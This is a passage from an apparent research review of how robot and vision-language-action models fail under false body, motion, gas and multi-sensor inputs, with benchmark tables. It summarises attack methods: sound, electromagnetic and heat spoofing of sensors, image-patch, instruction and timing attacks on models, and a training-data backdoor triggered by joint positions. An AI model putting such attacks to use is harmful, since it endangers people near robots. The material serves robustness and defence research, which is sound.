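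Force scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks. Fan and colleagues set their main limit at 200 N, based on a standard for contact between robots and people. A robot could stay within that limit while applying more than a hundred times the force needed to crush the tofu. *PAC-ACT* (2026) uses 60 N for a task that involves touching metal, and one model without force sensing had a median peak of 105 N. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) adds that the meaning of such scores depends on sensor quality as well as the threshold. The true force is known in a simulator, but if testers of a physical robot rely on its own fingertip sensors, a false reading could both cause excessive force and keep it out of the score.

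## Errors in a robot's sense of its own body

A false reading of a robot's own body can cause errors in the model that chooses its movements, the low-level controller that carries them out, or both. The largest public test so far, *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the model. It varies 11 properties of a simulated robot arm and its setup, such as the camera's position, the control rate and the accuracy of the reported hand position, while keeping the tasks the same. The benchmark appeared in October and covers nine models and 881,500 trials.

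### Noise in the reported hand position

One of the 11 tests adds random noise to the hand position and orientation that the model receives. The noise has five levels, with standard deviations of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 millimeters in position, paired with 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees in rotation. The gripper reading and the readings that the controller uses to move the arm stay accurate.

At the middle noise level, the eight models tested on the full benchmark succeeded in 93.1% of trials, compared with 93.2% without disturbance. Moving the camera by the middle amount cut their success to 44.8%. The strongest noise seriously reduced only one model's success.

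| Model | No noise | Strongest noise | Change in points | Use of body readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 77.7% | −19.9 | Relies on them |
| π0 | 91.9% | 87.9% | −4.0 | Small effect |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 94.7% | −1.9 | Small effect |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 95.8% | −1.5 | Small effect |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 96.1% | −0.9 | Small effect |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.8% | −0.1 | Hardly any effect |
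| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 84.5% | 0.0 | Never reads them |
| NORA | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.0 | Never reads them |
| LingBot-VA (long tasks only) | 95.0% | 97.2% | +2.2 | Never reads them |

NORA and MolmoAct appear perfectly robust to noise in the body readings because their code never passes those readings to the network. LingBot-VA doesn't use them either, so the noise cannot have caused its gain of 2.2 points. The team could not explain that gain and does not interpret differences of that size, so most of the small losses in the table can't support strong conclusions either.

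π0.5 does receive the readings but barely reacts to them. The team established this by comparing each model's first action with and without the strongest noise. The camera images are identical at that moment, so any change beyond the model's usual randomness must come from the false numbers. X-VLA's first action changed by 0.436, measured as the length of a vector of seven numbers that describe the movement. The change for π0.5 was 0.019, no larger than its normal variation between runs. The two figures may not be on quite the same scale, because X-VLA names a position for the hand to reach and π0.5 orders a small movement from the current position. The comparison of π0.5 with its own normal variation avoids that problem.

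A robustness score therefore needs a separate test of whether the model uses the input. Without one, no loss in performance can mean that the input is disconnected, that the model has learned to ignore it, or that the model relies on it but uses its camera to correct the errors. Only the last is evidence that the model can handle a faulty sensor. A developer who took NORA's score as evidence of robustness might connect the body readings in a later version and find that errors in them reduce performance.

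X-VLA's dependence on its body readings hurt its performance mainly when the errors in them were large and the tasks were long. With 20 millimeters of noise in the readings, it kept at least 90% of its usual success rate. With 50 millimeters, its success rate fell 12 points on tasks with varied objects and 31 points on the long tasks.

In another test, a calibration fault rotated every arm movement but left the reported hand position correct. Averaged over five levels of this fault, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of trials, compared with 75.1% for π0.5 and 67.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. This is probably because X-VLA aims for a fixed point and can correct the remaining error at every step, although its training also differs from the others'. Removing body readings to avoid false ones could therefore make a robot worse at coping with other faults.

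### The same noise inside the controller

The mild results for most models depend on the controller receiving accurate readings. In a follow-up with OpenVLA-OFT, the LIBERO-RIG team added the same noise to the controller's estimate of the arm's position and ran 100 trials at each noise level.

| Noise in hand position | Success, noise reaches the model only | Success, noise reaches the controller |
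|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

The model still succeeded 97.0% of the time when its body readings were replaced with random or frozen values, but the controller could not do without its readings. A real joint sensor usually supplies both the model and the controller, as on Figure's humanoid, so Cui, Wang and colleagues say their main test understates the effect of a real sensor fault.

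A small fault can produce an error this large. If an arm extends 70 centimeters and its shoulder sensor is wrong by 1.6 degrees, the hand's calculated position is off by about 2 centimeters.

The noise in LIBERO-RIG varies between readings and averages zero, whereas a badly calibrated sensor may be wrong by the same amount every time. A constant offset should largely cancel out for a model that commands small movements relative to the current position. If the start and end of a 5-centimeter movement both read 2 centimeters too far to the left, the hand still travels 5 centimeters. A model such as X-VLA instead sends the hand to a fixed point, so the same offset in the controller would leave the hand 2 centimeters to the right of that point. The benchmark does not test a constant offset in the reported position, so its ranking of models may not hold for that fault.

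LIBERO-RIG scores only task success. The published figures do not show whether the failures at 20 millimeters were harmless missed grasps or collisions with objects next to the target. Without a safety score, the entry for joints in the household robot's coverage grid stays at "received".

### How useful body readings are to a model

The August study by Zhao and colleagues seems to agree that π0.5 needs its body readings very little, since supplying a current reading raised success on short kitchen tasks only slightly. However, that study compared models trained separately with and without the readings. A model trained without them has learned to manage, while a model that learned to use them and then receives false ones has had no such chance. The small benefit of accurate readings is therefore no upper limit on the damage from false readings. (The touch experiments in *TacInno* showed the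 same asymmetry.)

Supplying readings as text raised success by 7.0 points on tasks that involved moving objects around, but by only 0.8 points on tasks with knobs and switches. Text was the only one of the five ways of supplying a single reading whose average gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The readings included the position of the robot's wheeled base in the room, so some of the benefit may come from knowing where the robot is rather than from body sense, strictly defined.

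A short history of readings helped more than a single reading on the longer tasks, but as the history was extended to as many as 96 readings, control eventually got worse, especially with knobs and switches. A history also gave the readings more influence over the planned action. Zhao and colleagues switched the readings off in trained models and measured how far the planned action shifted, as a fraction of the distance between the action planned without readings and an expert's action. With readings fed directly into the module that generates movements, the shift was 17% for one reading and 38% for eight. A model that makes good use of its recent movements may therefore be more vulnerable to errors in the record of them, but the study didn't test false readings.

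Accurate readings can also mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which a robot relies on its progress through a movement and treats a task as complete, although the camera shows it failed. A household robot with this weakness might close its hand beside a cup, lift the empty hand and go on to pour.

### When a joint does not obey

A joint sensor can be accurate while the joint itself is faulty. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated joints that were locked, had a restricted range or had too much friction. The model's readings and commands remained intact, but the arm no longer followed the commands correctly.

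Locking one joint reduced π0.5's success rate from 96.6% to an average of 48.4% across the seven joints. Success depended heavily on which joint was locked, ranging from 0% for one near the base to 86.9% for one near the hand. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since a locked joint can put the target out of reach. Friction leaves every position reachable, but the strongest friction setting still cut average success to 55.1%.

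Jo and colleagues also locked a joint for part of a task and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model went on to finish the task. The arm had drifted into positions unlike those in the model's training, and restoring the joint was not enough to bring it back.

These faults seem much more damaging than the false readings in LIBERO-RIG. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues also found that models were less robust to perturbed actions than to perturbed observations. But the faults are not comparable in size, because a locked joint is extreme, while even the strongest noise in LIBERO-RIG left the controller with the true readings.

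A faulty joint can be hard to tell from a faulty sensor. Suppose a controller orders an elbow to bend by 10 degrees and the sensor's reading does not change. The elbow may have jammed, or it may have bent while the sensor stuck. Pushing harder might free a jammed elbow, but if only the sensor is stuck, pushing harder moves the arm further than intended. A camera or a measurement of the motor's effort could help distinguish the two cases, but neither LIBERO-RIG nor Jo and colleagues tested this ambiguity.

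One proposed remedy is a small network that infers which joint is faulty from recent joint movements and adjusts the commands from the robot's control model. With locked joints, the network raised the average success rate of one such model, π0.5, from 48.4% to 55.2%. On a real arm with one of two joints locked, π0.5 failed every trial at placing a bowl, while the corrected version succeeded in most. The correction depends on accurate joint readings, so a stuck sensor could presumably make the network adjust the commands to a healthy arm.

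### Interference with motion sensors

Drones and walking robots also need inertial sensors. Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure changes in speed, both usually with a tiny moving part on a chip. Sound can shake that part and produce a reading of motion that never happened.

Security researchers have studied this weakness on real hardware for more than a decade. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues found seven of 15 types of gyroscope susceptible to sound and used it to force consumer drones out of the air, as IBTimes UK reported. Because the weakness depends on the component, a result for one robot may not apply to another with a different chip.

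Later work extended the attack to more devices and aimed for more control over them. *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices*, a page on demonstrations from 2017, shows a hoverboard, a drone, a virtual-reality headset and a phone. The subtitle of *Injected and Delivered* (2018) refers to "Fabricating Implicit Control over Actuation Systems". With that much control, an attacker could in principle steer a machine rather than just crash it.

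In 2023, Jang, Cho and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to corrupt data travelling from a drone's motion sensor to its control unit. The attack works regardless of the sensor's type or maker, and they demonstrated it on real drones. A more accurate gyroscope would not protect against it, because the error arises after the measurement.

False motion readings can also cause errors in a robot's vision. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the motion sensor in a stabilized camera mount, which could make a tracking system switch to the wrong target. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models against a related attack, in which false motion readings cause a camera's stabilizer to blur the picture. The paper's eight attacks target cameras and microphones, and none falsifies the joint or hand readings that some of these models receive.

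The published case that humanoids are vulnerable to sensor attacks rests largely on analogy. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) lists demonstrated attacks on motion sensors and on the magnetic sensors that measure joint angles, and argues that they apply to any robot with the same type of sensor. This argument is reasonable for the sensor but weaker for the whole robot, because the rest of the system may reject the false reading. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that combining several sensors in road vehicles reduces the effect of such attacks on deployed systems.

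### Defenses and their costs

Researchers disagree about how easily hardware can stop these attacks. Jang and colleagues write that other sensors or even cheap plastic shielding can counter the sound attacks. According to *Banshee*, however, acoustic insulation adds weight, cost and complexity, and strong sound may still get through. Changing the sensor's circuits or the timing of its measurements can also help, but Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, point out that these changes, like shielding, require modified hardware. That makes them all hard to apply to robots already in use.

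Software can look for implausible readings, but a capable attacker may not produce any. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) distinguishes attacks that fill the signal with arbitrary values from attacks that replace it completely, for instance with a recording of earlier readings. Anomaly checks can detect the arbitrary values, but a recording of normal flight contains no anomaly, even though its readings are false when replayed.

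To detect a replay, the software needs information from another source. One approach predicts the motion the machine's commands should cause and compares the prediction with the reading. Another compares the gyroscope with a compass or with the apparent motion of the camera image. For factory robots, *ViSTR-GP* (2025) checks the arm's reported state against independent visual evidence. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) does the reverse, using body readings to detect attacks on vision.

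After detecting a false reading, a robot still has to decide what to do next. A drone cannot ignore its gyroscope, and a walking humanoid that cuts its power will fall. Jeong and colleagues therefore worked on recovering the true reading from the disturbed signal. *Banshee* reports that a simpler measure, limiting how fast its camera mount can turn once the system detects an attack, lowered the attack success rate. The equivalent for a household robot might be to move slowly, although that would do little to keep it balanced.

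A compromised model can make a robot misbehave even when its sensors are accurate. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a study in which poisoned training data caused a robot to carry out an attacker's chosen behavior when its joints started in particular positions.

### The gap between simulation and hardware research

Simulation and hardware studies have so far examined different parts of the problem. Shi and colleagues' study of a walking robot, included in the table, comes closest to combining the two.

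| Study | False information | Source of the error | System tested | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG | Hand position and orientation | Random noise in software | Vision-language-action models, simulated arm | Task success |
| Son and colleagues | Rotation | Adversary using sound | Consumer drones | Loss of flight |
| Jang and colleagues | Motion-sensor data | Adversary using electromagnetic interference | Real drones | Corrupted sensor data |
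| *Banshee* | Motion of a camera mount | Adversary using sound | Visual tracking system | Wrong target |
| Lu and colleagues | Images and speech | Physical attacks, simulated and real | Vision-language-action models | Task failure |
| Shi and colleagues | Body orientation, along with walking commands | Adversary in software | Learned walking controller, simulated and real | Falls |

LIBERO-RIG tests current models, but its random noise is weak evidence of how they would respond to an attacker who chooses each error. The drone studies test real attacks on real sensors, but the controllers are mostly older and do not use a vision-language-action model. Combining the two sets of results would require assuming, without much support, that interference produces errors like the simulated ones and that a modern model would respond to those errors as it does to random noise.

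Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* that random tests can miss failures an adversary could cause. They pushed a simulated four-legged robot in four standard ways, mostly at random, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. A neural network trained to choose pushes within the same limit made it fall every time. By a common statistical rule, no failures in 1,000 random trials suggests a failure rate below about 0.3%, but that estimate applies only to random pushes, not to pushes chosen to make the robot fall.

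The team then attacked the more robust controller that had helped win an underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the robot's reported orientation by up to 3 degrees and alter its walking commands. Together, these changes destabilized the robot in simulation and in real tests, which the team stopped just before the fall to protect the hardware. With orientation errors of at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings. The 3-degree limit is realistic because the robot's ordinary orientation error reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.

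Orientation errors of up to 3 degrees did not make the robot fall on their own, so an attacker who could disturb only its motion sensors by that much would presumably have failed. Shi and colleagues did not try larger errors in that test. They also left out joint sensors, reasoning that modern ones have negligible errors. This is sensible for working sensors but leaves faults and attacks untested.

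After the team exposed the controller to these attacks in 5% of its simulated practice, newly trained adversaries could not topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. It still followed walking commands about as accurately as before. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies a similar idea to humanoids and concentrates the errors on the few moments when the robot is most vulnerable.

All of these adversaries changed numbers in software, so the experiments do not show that sound or electromagnetic interference could produce the necessary sequence of errors. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has the same limitation, although it scores attacks against safety specifications instead of task success. As of December 2026, no public study appears to have scored whether a robot controlled by a vision-language-action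 model behaves safely when its joint or orientation readings are physically falsified.

None of these studies measured harm to people. Falls and crashes are closer to injury than a failed grasp is, but they are still things that happen to the machine. A 50-kilogram walking robot that fell onto someone could cause harm rated S4 or S5 on Feng and colleagues' severity scale, but this is a projection. The worst results these experiments reproduced were a robot losing its balance and a drone failing to stay in the air.

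## Evidence on gas and odor sensors

Few robots act on gas readings, and researchers know far more about how gas sensors go wrong on their own than about how an attacker could exploit those errors. The sensors are prone to error because they measure concentration indirectly, through the electrical effect of a chemical reaction that heat, moisture and other gases also affect.

### From a chemical reaction to a concentration

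Morand, Boubrima and colleagues, in *HeatPulse*, describe the steps for a low-cost nitrogen dioxide sensor. The gas reacts in an electrochemical cell and produces a small current, which a circuit turns into a voltage. Because the voltage also depends on temperature, a separate thermometer in the device supplies a correction. Software then calculates

concentration = (*V* − *V*₀ − *c*(*T* − 25)) / *s*,

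where *V* is the measured voltage, *V*₀ is the voltage without the gas, and *T* is the temperature in °C. The voltage changes by *c* for each degree and by *s* for each part per billion (ppb) of gas.

Suppose *c* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, and the voltage is 6 millivolts above its gas-free level on a 35°C day. The heat accounts for 3 of the 6 millivolts, so the concentration is 15 ppb. Without the correction, the reading would be 30 ppb.

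Many electronic noses and gas-seeking robots use metal-oxide sensors. Gas changes the electrical resistance of the sensor's heated surface, and software estimates the gas concentration by comparing that resistance with the sensor's resistance in clean air. In *Calibration-Free Gas Source Localization with Mobile Robots*, Jin, Duranceau and colleagues (2026) used a sensor model whose clean-air resistance can be anywhere from 100 to 1,500 kilohms when it leaves the factory. By their formula for ethanol, software that assumed 100 kilohms for a sensor whose actual value was 1,500 would get the concentration wrong by a factor of about 70. Calibration corrects this error, but only until humidity, temperature or age changes the sensor's response.

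### False alarms and missed gas

Drift is a gradual change in how a sensor responds to the same gas under the same conditions, caused by aging and by residues of earlier gases. Upward drift in the reading may eventually set off the alarm in clean air, while downward drift means that it takes more gas to set it off. Humidity can have the same effects within minutes, for instance when a pan boils beside the sensor.

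Mixtures cause a different problem for an electronic nose, which identifies a gas by the pattern of responses across its sensors. In *Online gas classification at the edge*, Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026) exposed a sensor array to ethylene, methane and carbon monoxide in random order. A simple linear classifier was right 92.3% of the time with single gases, but only 56.3% of the time when the sequence included two-gas mixtures. A more flexible classifier was right 94.0% of the time with single gases and 80.0% with mixtures included, so better software recovers much of the lost accuracy. Some of the drop comes from the larger number of possible answers.

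Unfamiliar mixtures are harder still. In *SmellNet*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the proportions of ingredients such as garlic and clove from sensor readings. The model scored 50.2% for getting the proportions right to within a tenth on mixtures from its training data, but 16.0% on new mixtures, which are common in kitchens.

Juny Pina and colleagues also ran a carbon monoxide detector on a low-power chip, and it classified 74.6% of readings correctly. Only a third of the test exposures contained carbon monoxide, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 67%. The chip was more useful than that comparison suggests because the team set its threshold to balance missed gas against false alarms. Its accuracy was still far too low for an alarm. Household alarms avoid much of the difficulty by using a sensor designed for one gas.

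The sensors in that array took 20 to 40 seconds to respond. The one on Jin and colleagues' wheeled robot was faster, responding in about 2 seconds and recovering in 4.6 seconds. At its top speed of 0.27 meters per second, the robot still travels about half a meter during the response and 1.2 meters during the recovery. The peak reading therefore comes after the robot has passed the strongest gas, and is weaker than if the robot had stopped. A robot with this delay could drive into a leak before its alarm sounds and keep reporting gas after it has left.

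A gas can change into another before the robot arrives. France and Daescu (2025), in *Diffusion Graph Neural Networks for Robustness in Olfaction Sensors and Datasets*, give the example of nitric oxide, which can quickly turn into nitrogen dioxide. A drone carrying only a nitric oxide sensor might then miss it.

Researchers often deal with drift and poor calibration by ignoring the absolute reading. Jin and colleagues ranked each measurement against the others from the same search. In wind-tunnel trials with two uncalibrated sensors, this method located an ethanol source, while the usual method, based on concentration values, did not settle on the right place. In *SmellNet*, giving models the change over 25 readings instead of the raw signal raised accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. These methods suit searching and recognition, but a safety alarm needs the absolute level. Ranking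 can show a robot that gas is strongest near the stove, but not whether the amount is dangerous. A slow leak may also barely change the signal over 25 readings.

### A benchmark score that came from drift

Drift can also make gas-recognition software look better than it is. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examined a 2013 dataset that at least 17 publications had used to test gas classifiers. The dataset contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. Each recording begins with 20 seconds of air before the gas enters.

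The times in the file names showed that the original researchers had recorded the gases in batches, often weeks apart, instead of in random order. The sensors' clean-air readings drifted over those months, so they indicated roughly when a recording was made and therefore which gas was being recorded.

Dennler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, before any gas had entered the tunnel. It identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten gases. Even after they subtracted each recording's starting value, a standard correction for drift, accuracy was again clearly above chance five seconds into the recordings, 15 seconds before the gas entered the tunnel.

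The team then selected three gases recorded close together in time and left out the sensor that drifted most. After they subtracted the starting value, accuracy stayed near chance (33%) until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%. The same classifier had reached nearly 100% on the full dataset, although ten gases should be harder to tell apart than three. The 60% may understate what the sensors can do, because the selected sensors were to one side of the gas stream and probably received less gas.

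A classifier that had learned from drift would lose most of its apparent accuracy in a home, where the date would not reveal which gas is present. Running the classifier on sensor readings from before the gas arrives exposes the problem, much as removing the images from EmbodiSafety showed how well a model could score without them. Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting gases in random order or, failing that, training and testing on batches from different times. Feng, Dai and colleagues recorded each of 50 foods on six different days and kept the last day for testing. Their best model identified 63.3% correctly.

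### A laboratory robot that stops for vapor

Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT*, tested a mobile robot that moves samples around a chemistry laboratory. Besides cameras, it carries sensors for volatile organic compounds, vapors that many solvents give off. While driving, it halts if the vapor level exceeds 2.5 parts per million or an image classifier detects a hazard on the floor. A second vision model then assesses the scene, and the robot either continues or waits for a person's permission.

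The team set the threshold by averaging readings from sealed vials of acetone, ethanol and isopropanol. They describe 2.5 ppm as a representative value for substances of low to moderate risk, since no single limit suits every chemical. An average of safe readings is a questionable alarm threshold, because some of those readings will exceed it unless they are all identical. The sensor also responds to these vapors regardless of how toxic they are.

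| Task | Gas sensing alone | Image classifier alone | Full system, 20 runs per task | Extra time without a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a station | 88% | 96.7% | 100% | 8% |
| Picking up a rack of vials | 90% | 96% | 100% | 15% |
| Placing a rack | 90% | 92% | 100% | 57% |

The success rate was 88% because in three trials a hazard appeared suddenly and the robot did not halt immediately. Veeramani and colleagues do not report the total number of trials, but three failures would fit a total of 25. If there were 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%.

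In the two tasks with vials, isopropanol hazards often produced readings below the threshold. Other failures involved partly closed vials, or open ones in the slots farthest from the sensor. A lower threshold would detect more of the isopropanol but also cause more alarms from sealed vials.

The full system made no errors in 60 runs, 30 of which included a hazard. That is too few runs to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the system "completely avoids" missed hazards and false alarms. With no misses in 30 hazards, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

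The driving procedure might also let the robot continue despite an invisible gas leak, because after a vapor alarm the vision model decides whether the robot may drive on. The 60 runs did not test this case, as their hazards were spills and solid objects. They also involved no attacker and no false gas readings.

### A falsified reading from a stand-alone sensor

The evidence that an attacker can falsify a gas reading comes from a sensor with no robot or AI model attached. In May and June 2024, Morand and colleagues disturbed a nitrogen dioxide sensor with localized heating, without touching it. The heat affected the cell but not the separate thermometer, which still read about 26°C, so the temperature correction formula could not remove the error.

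Indoors, the sensor's reading rose by about 15 ppb while a reference instrument measured an average of about 5 ppb, so the reading was roughly four times the true concentration. Outdoors, it rose by 11 ppb when the reference instrument measured about 15 ppb. The rise was temporary, and the reading later swung about as far in the other direction. Indoors, that swing would imply a negative concentration, which software could reject as impossible.

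Morand and colleagues argue that such an attack could trigger a false alarm or suppress a real one. But they measured only the reading, and an alarm that averages over a longer period might not react to a short jump. As a defense, they propose shielding the cell and the thermometer together and circulating air between them, so that the thermometer also registers unnatural heating.

The result is relevant to homes because dedicated gas alarms often use electrochemical cells too, but the experiment did not include a carbon monoxide alarm. The findings are weaker evidence about metal-oxide sensors, which work on a different principle. The paper also cites earlier research that used light to interfere with optical smoke detectors, so demonstrated weaknesses in air monitors extend beyond nitrogen dioxide sensors.

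### Combining smell with vision and language

Newer systems link gas readings to images and words, but their published tests mostly measure recognition or navigation. *COLIP-2*, released in July 2026, identified the source substance from new sensor readings 90% of the time and matched readings to the correct image 72% of the time. Its developer, Scentience, warns that the model does not account for sensor drift or environmental effects and must not be used as a leak or toxicity detector. The model is based on food odors and treats carbon monoxide as outside its range, so a household robot that used it would still need a separate alarm.

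Scentience reports no adversarial tests of *COLIP-2*. In its harshest experiment, the company deliberately overtrained part of the model until it collapsed. The share of molecules for which the top-ranked odor word was correct fell from 62.7% to 2.5%. The experiment did not test how the model responds to a false gas reading.

Scentience also describes a safeguard for its network of sensors, which learn from one another. Each device compares what it has learned with summaries from similar devices before accepting an update, which should limit the influence of a single faulty sensor. The company gives no results for this safeguard, and it might not help if many sensors drifted in the same way.

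The drone in *Chasing Ghosts* (February 2026) found an ethanol source in all five trials of each task on a 200-square-meter indoor course. Average search times ranged from 94 to 122 seconds, depending on the sensors and software. The drone used its camera only near the end to confirm the source, which saved a few seconds.

The team counted a trial as a success if the drone landed within a meter of the source. Landing that close to a toxic or flammable leak could be dangerous. The team tested one substance from one source at a time, without decoys or falsified readings. A decoy would be a useful test, since France and Daescu warn that robots can attribute an odor to the wrong object.

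### The search for adversarial tests

A few searches of research preprints and the web in December 2026 found no public red-teaming of robots that act on chemical sensing and no published attack on an electronic nose. Such work may still exist, because the searches did not cover news reports and companies may have run tests without publishing them. The experiments on false spoken alarms do not test chemical sensing, because a false spoken report of a gas leak does not affect the gas sensor.

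*PREVENT* is the closest to a safety test of gas and odor sensing, since the team changed the vapor level and scored whether the robot halted. That would count as "varied" in the household robot's coverage grid. However, the trials used solvent vapors around one laboratory robot and were not a public benchmark with a carbon monoxide alarm, so the grid's entries for the gas alarm remain at "none".

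## Experiments that disturb or compare several senses

Experiments on several inputs can show whether a robot uses its other inputs when one gives a false reading. Researchers call these experiments cross-modal, but the term covers three quite different designs.

### Three designs with one name

Some researchers disturb several inputs at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, made objects that a self-driving car's software failed to detect with either its camera or its lidar.

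Other researchers corrupt one input to change the output a system computes from all of them. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which Cheng and colleagues undermined a multi-sensor driving system by attacking only its camera.

Experiments can also change only the timing of the inputs and leave the content of every input intact. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) paired current camera images with slightly old lidar data, and vice versa.

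A defense that compares two inputs can expose a single false one, because the two then disagree, but it may reveal nothing if both are wrong in the same way. Late data and replayed motion readings can pass a filter that removes implausible readings.

### Camera and lidar in road vehicles

The evidence is most developed for cars, partly because researchers can use large collections of synchronized recordings and complete driving software. Cao and colleagues tested their objects in 100 recorded driving scenes with perception software from two open-source systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, meaning that the software missed the object with both sensors. In a miniature test with real sensors and a printed traffic cone, the attack worked at 18 of 20 positions, although the same software had detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. In a driving simulator,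 the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

In the simulator's logs, the camera and lidar software each missed the altered cone in every frame, so a better rule for combining their detections would not have helped. With the best defense the team tried, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. However, the team had full knowledge of the software and did not run the complete test on a real car. Both driving systems also combine finished detections by fixed rules, so the results may not apply to models that learn how to combine raw sensor data.

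Shahriar and colleagues measured how well two learned fusion models, MVXNet and BEVFusion, detected objects when data arrived one frame late. They scored detection on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and object | Late input | Score without delay | Score with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | Lidar | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | Lidar | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | Lidar | 73.2 | 32.9 |
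| BEVFusion, cars | Camera | 88.8 | About 82 |
| BEVFusion, cars | Lidar | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, cars | Both | 88.8 | 9.6 |

The first row is the 88.5% reduction that *Safety in Embodied AI* cites. Late lidar data made MVXNet place some cars where they had been a moment earlier and miss others. The score penalizes both errors, so the reduction does not mean that the model stopped detecting most cars. The recordings used for MVXNet contain about ten lidar frames per second, and a car traveling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 meters between frames.

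In the last row, both sensors were delayed by the same amount, which removed the mismatch between them, but BEVFusion did even worse. Much of its loss therefore probably came from using old data.

Tracking gives clearer evidence that mismatched timing between the inputs reduces accuracy. In a third model, which follows cars from frame to frame, delaying the camera by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both inputs by the same five frames cut it by only 1.4%, while random delays that differed between the inputs cut it by 60.5%. This model depended more on its camera, whereas camera delays hardly affected MVXNet.

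In simulated driving, old lidar data led Autoware to miss an oncoming truck and collide with it. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The team reported no failure rate for these demonstrations and did not test a physical vehicle. An attacker would need access to the vehicle's internal network.

Delays can cause similar errors even without an attacker. A robot hand moving at half a meter per second travels 5 centimeters in a tenth of a second, which is enough to miss a cup. But a robot arm's tasks and speeds differ so much from a car's that the driving scores can't predict how often such misses would happen.

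### Disturbing images, instructions and movements

Research on robot models has covered fewer sensors. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 disturbances in four groups: the robot's movements, camera images, surroundings and written instructions. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST on simulated tabletop tasks.

Noise in the movements reduced success the most. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% when the noise was 2.5% of the largest permitted value, and to zero at 5%. Noise in the camera images severely reduced success only at high levels. Movement noise may be more harmful because an error puts the arm in a position unlike those in the training data, which makes the next movement less reliable, so errors accumulate.

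However, movements are a model's output, so this result does not show which of the model's senses is most vulnerable. Guo's team also scaled each disturbance to its maximum value, but a 5% error in every movement is not obviously equivalent to a 5% error in pixel brightness. Although the team describes its tests as multi-modal, none of the 17 disturbances changed sound, touch or joint readings.

In the same study, BYOVLA, a method that protects π0 from visual distractions, raised its success rate by an average of 4.0 percentage points under the camera disturbances but did not raise it under the non-visual ones. Guo and colleagues instead trained π0 against all four groups of disturbances, which raised its success rate by an average of 12.6 points across the 17 disturbances. On a real arm, their version's success rate was 65.6 points higher than the original's when both had learned from 25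 demonstrations, and 30 points higher with 100.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested combined attacks on images and instructions against a version of OpenVLA trained for the same kind of simulated tasks.

| What the team changed | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction only, eight methods | 39.9% to 82.3% |
| Random noise in the image, six kinds | 48.5% to 84.9% |
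| Image patch on an object | 75.4% |
| Image patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Image and instruction together | 95.6% to 100% |

The patch on the arm already made every trial fail, so the joint attack could not do better. The results therefore do not show that attacking two inputs is more effective than attacking one.

The table from Yan's team also gives no failure rate without an attack. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports that OpenVLA failed 22% to 47% of undisturbed trials on the same four groups of tasks. If the version that Yan's team attacked was similar, ordinary failures could account for much of the lower failure rates in their table.

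The joint results are also hard to interpret because they pair each group of tasks with the other three but never with itself. This suggests that the team combined scenes and instructions from different groups, in which case some of the tasks may have been impossible for any robot. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the model's link between image and text is "sufficient and necessary" to make it fail. To prove that it is necessary, they would have to show that the model never fails while the link is intact.

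### Changing only the sound

The audio-swap test for ListenVLA isolates hearing more cleanly. Fan and colleagues gave each model two different recordings in turn and kept the images, instruction, robot state and random starting noise the same. They measured the average difference between the two sets of planned movements. The test covered 48 moments, six from each of the eight simulated tasks.

| Model | Change in planned movements | Tasks completed in separate trials |
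|---|---|---|
| GR00T, without sound | 0 | 31.25% |
| HEAR | 0.029 | 33.00% |
| ManiWAV | 0.058 | 13.25% |
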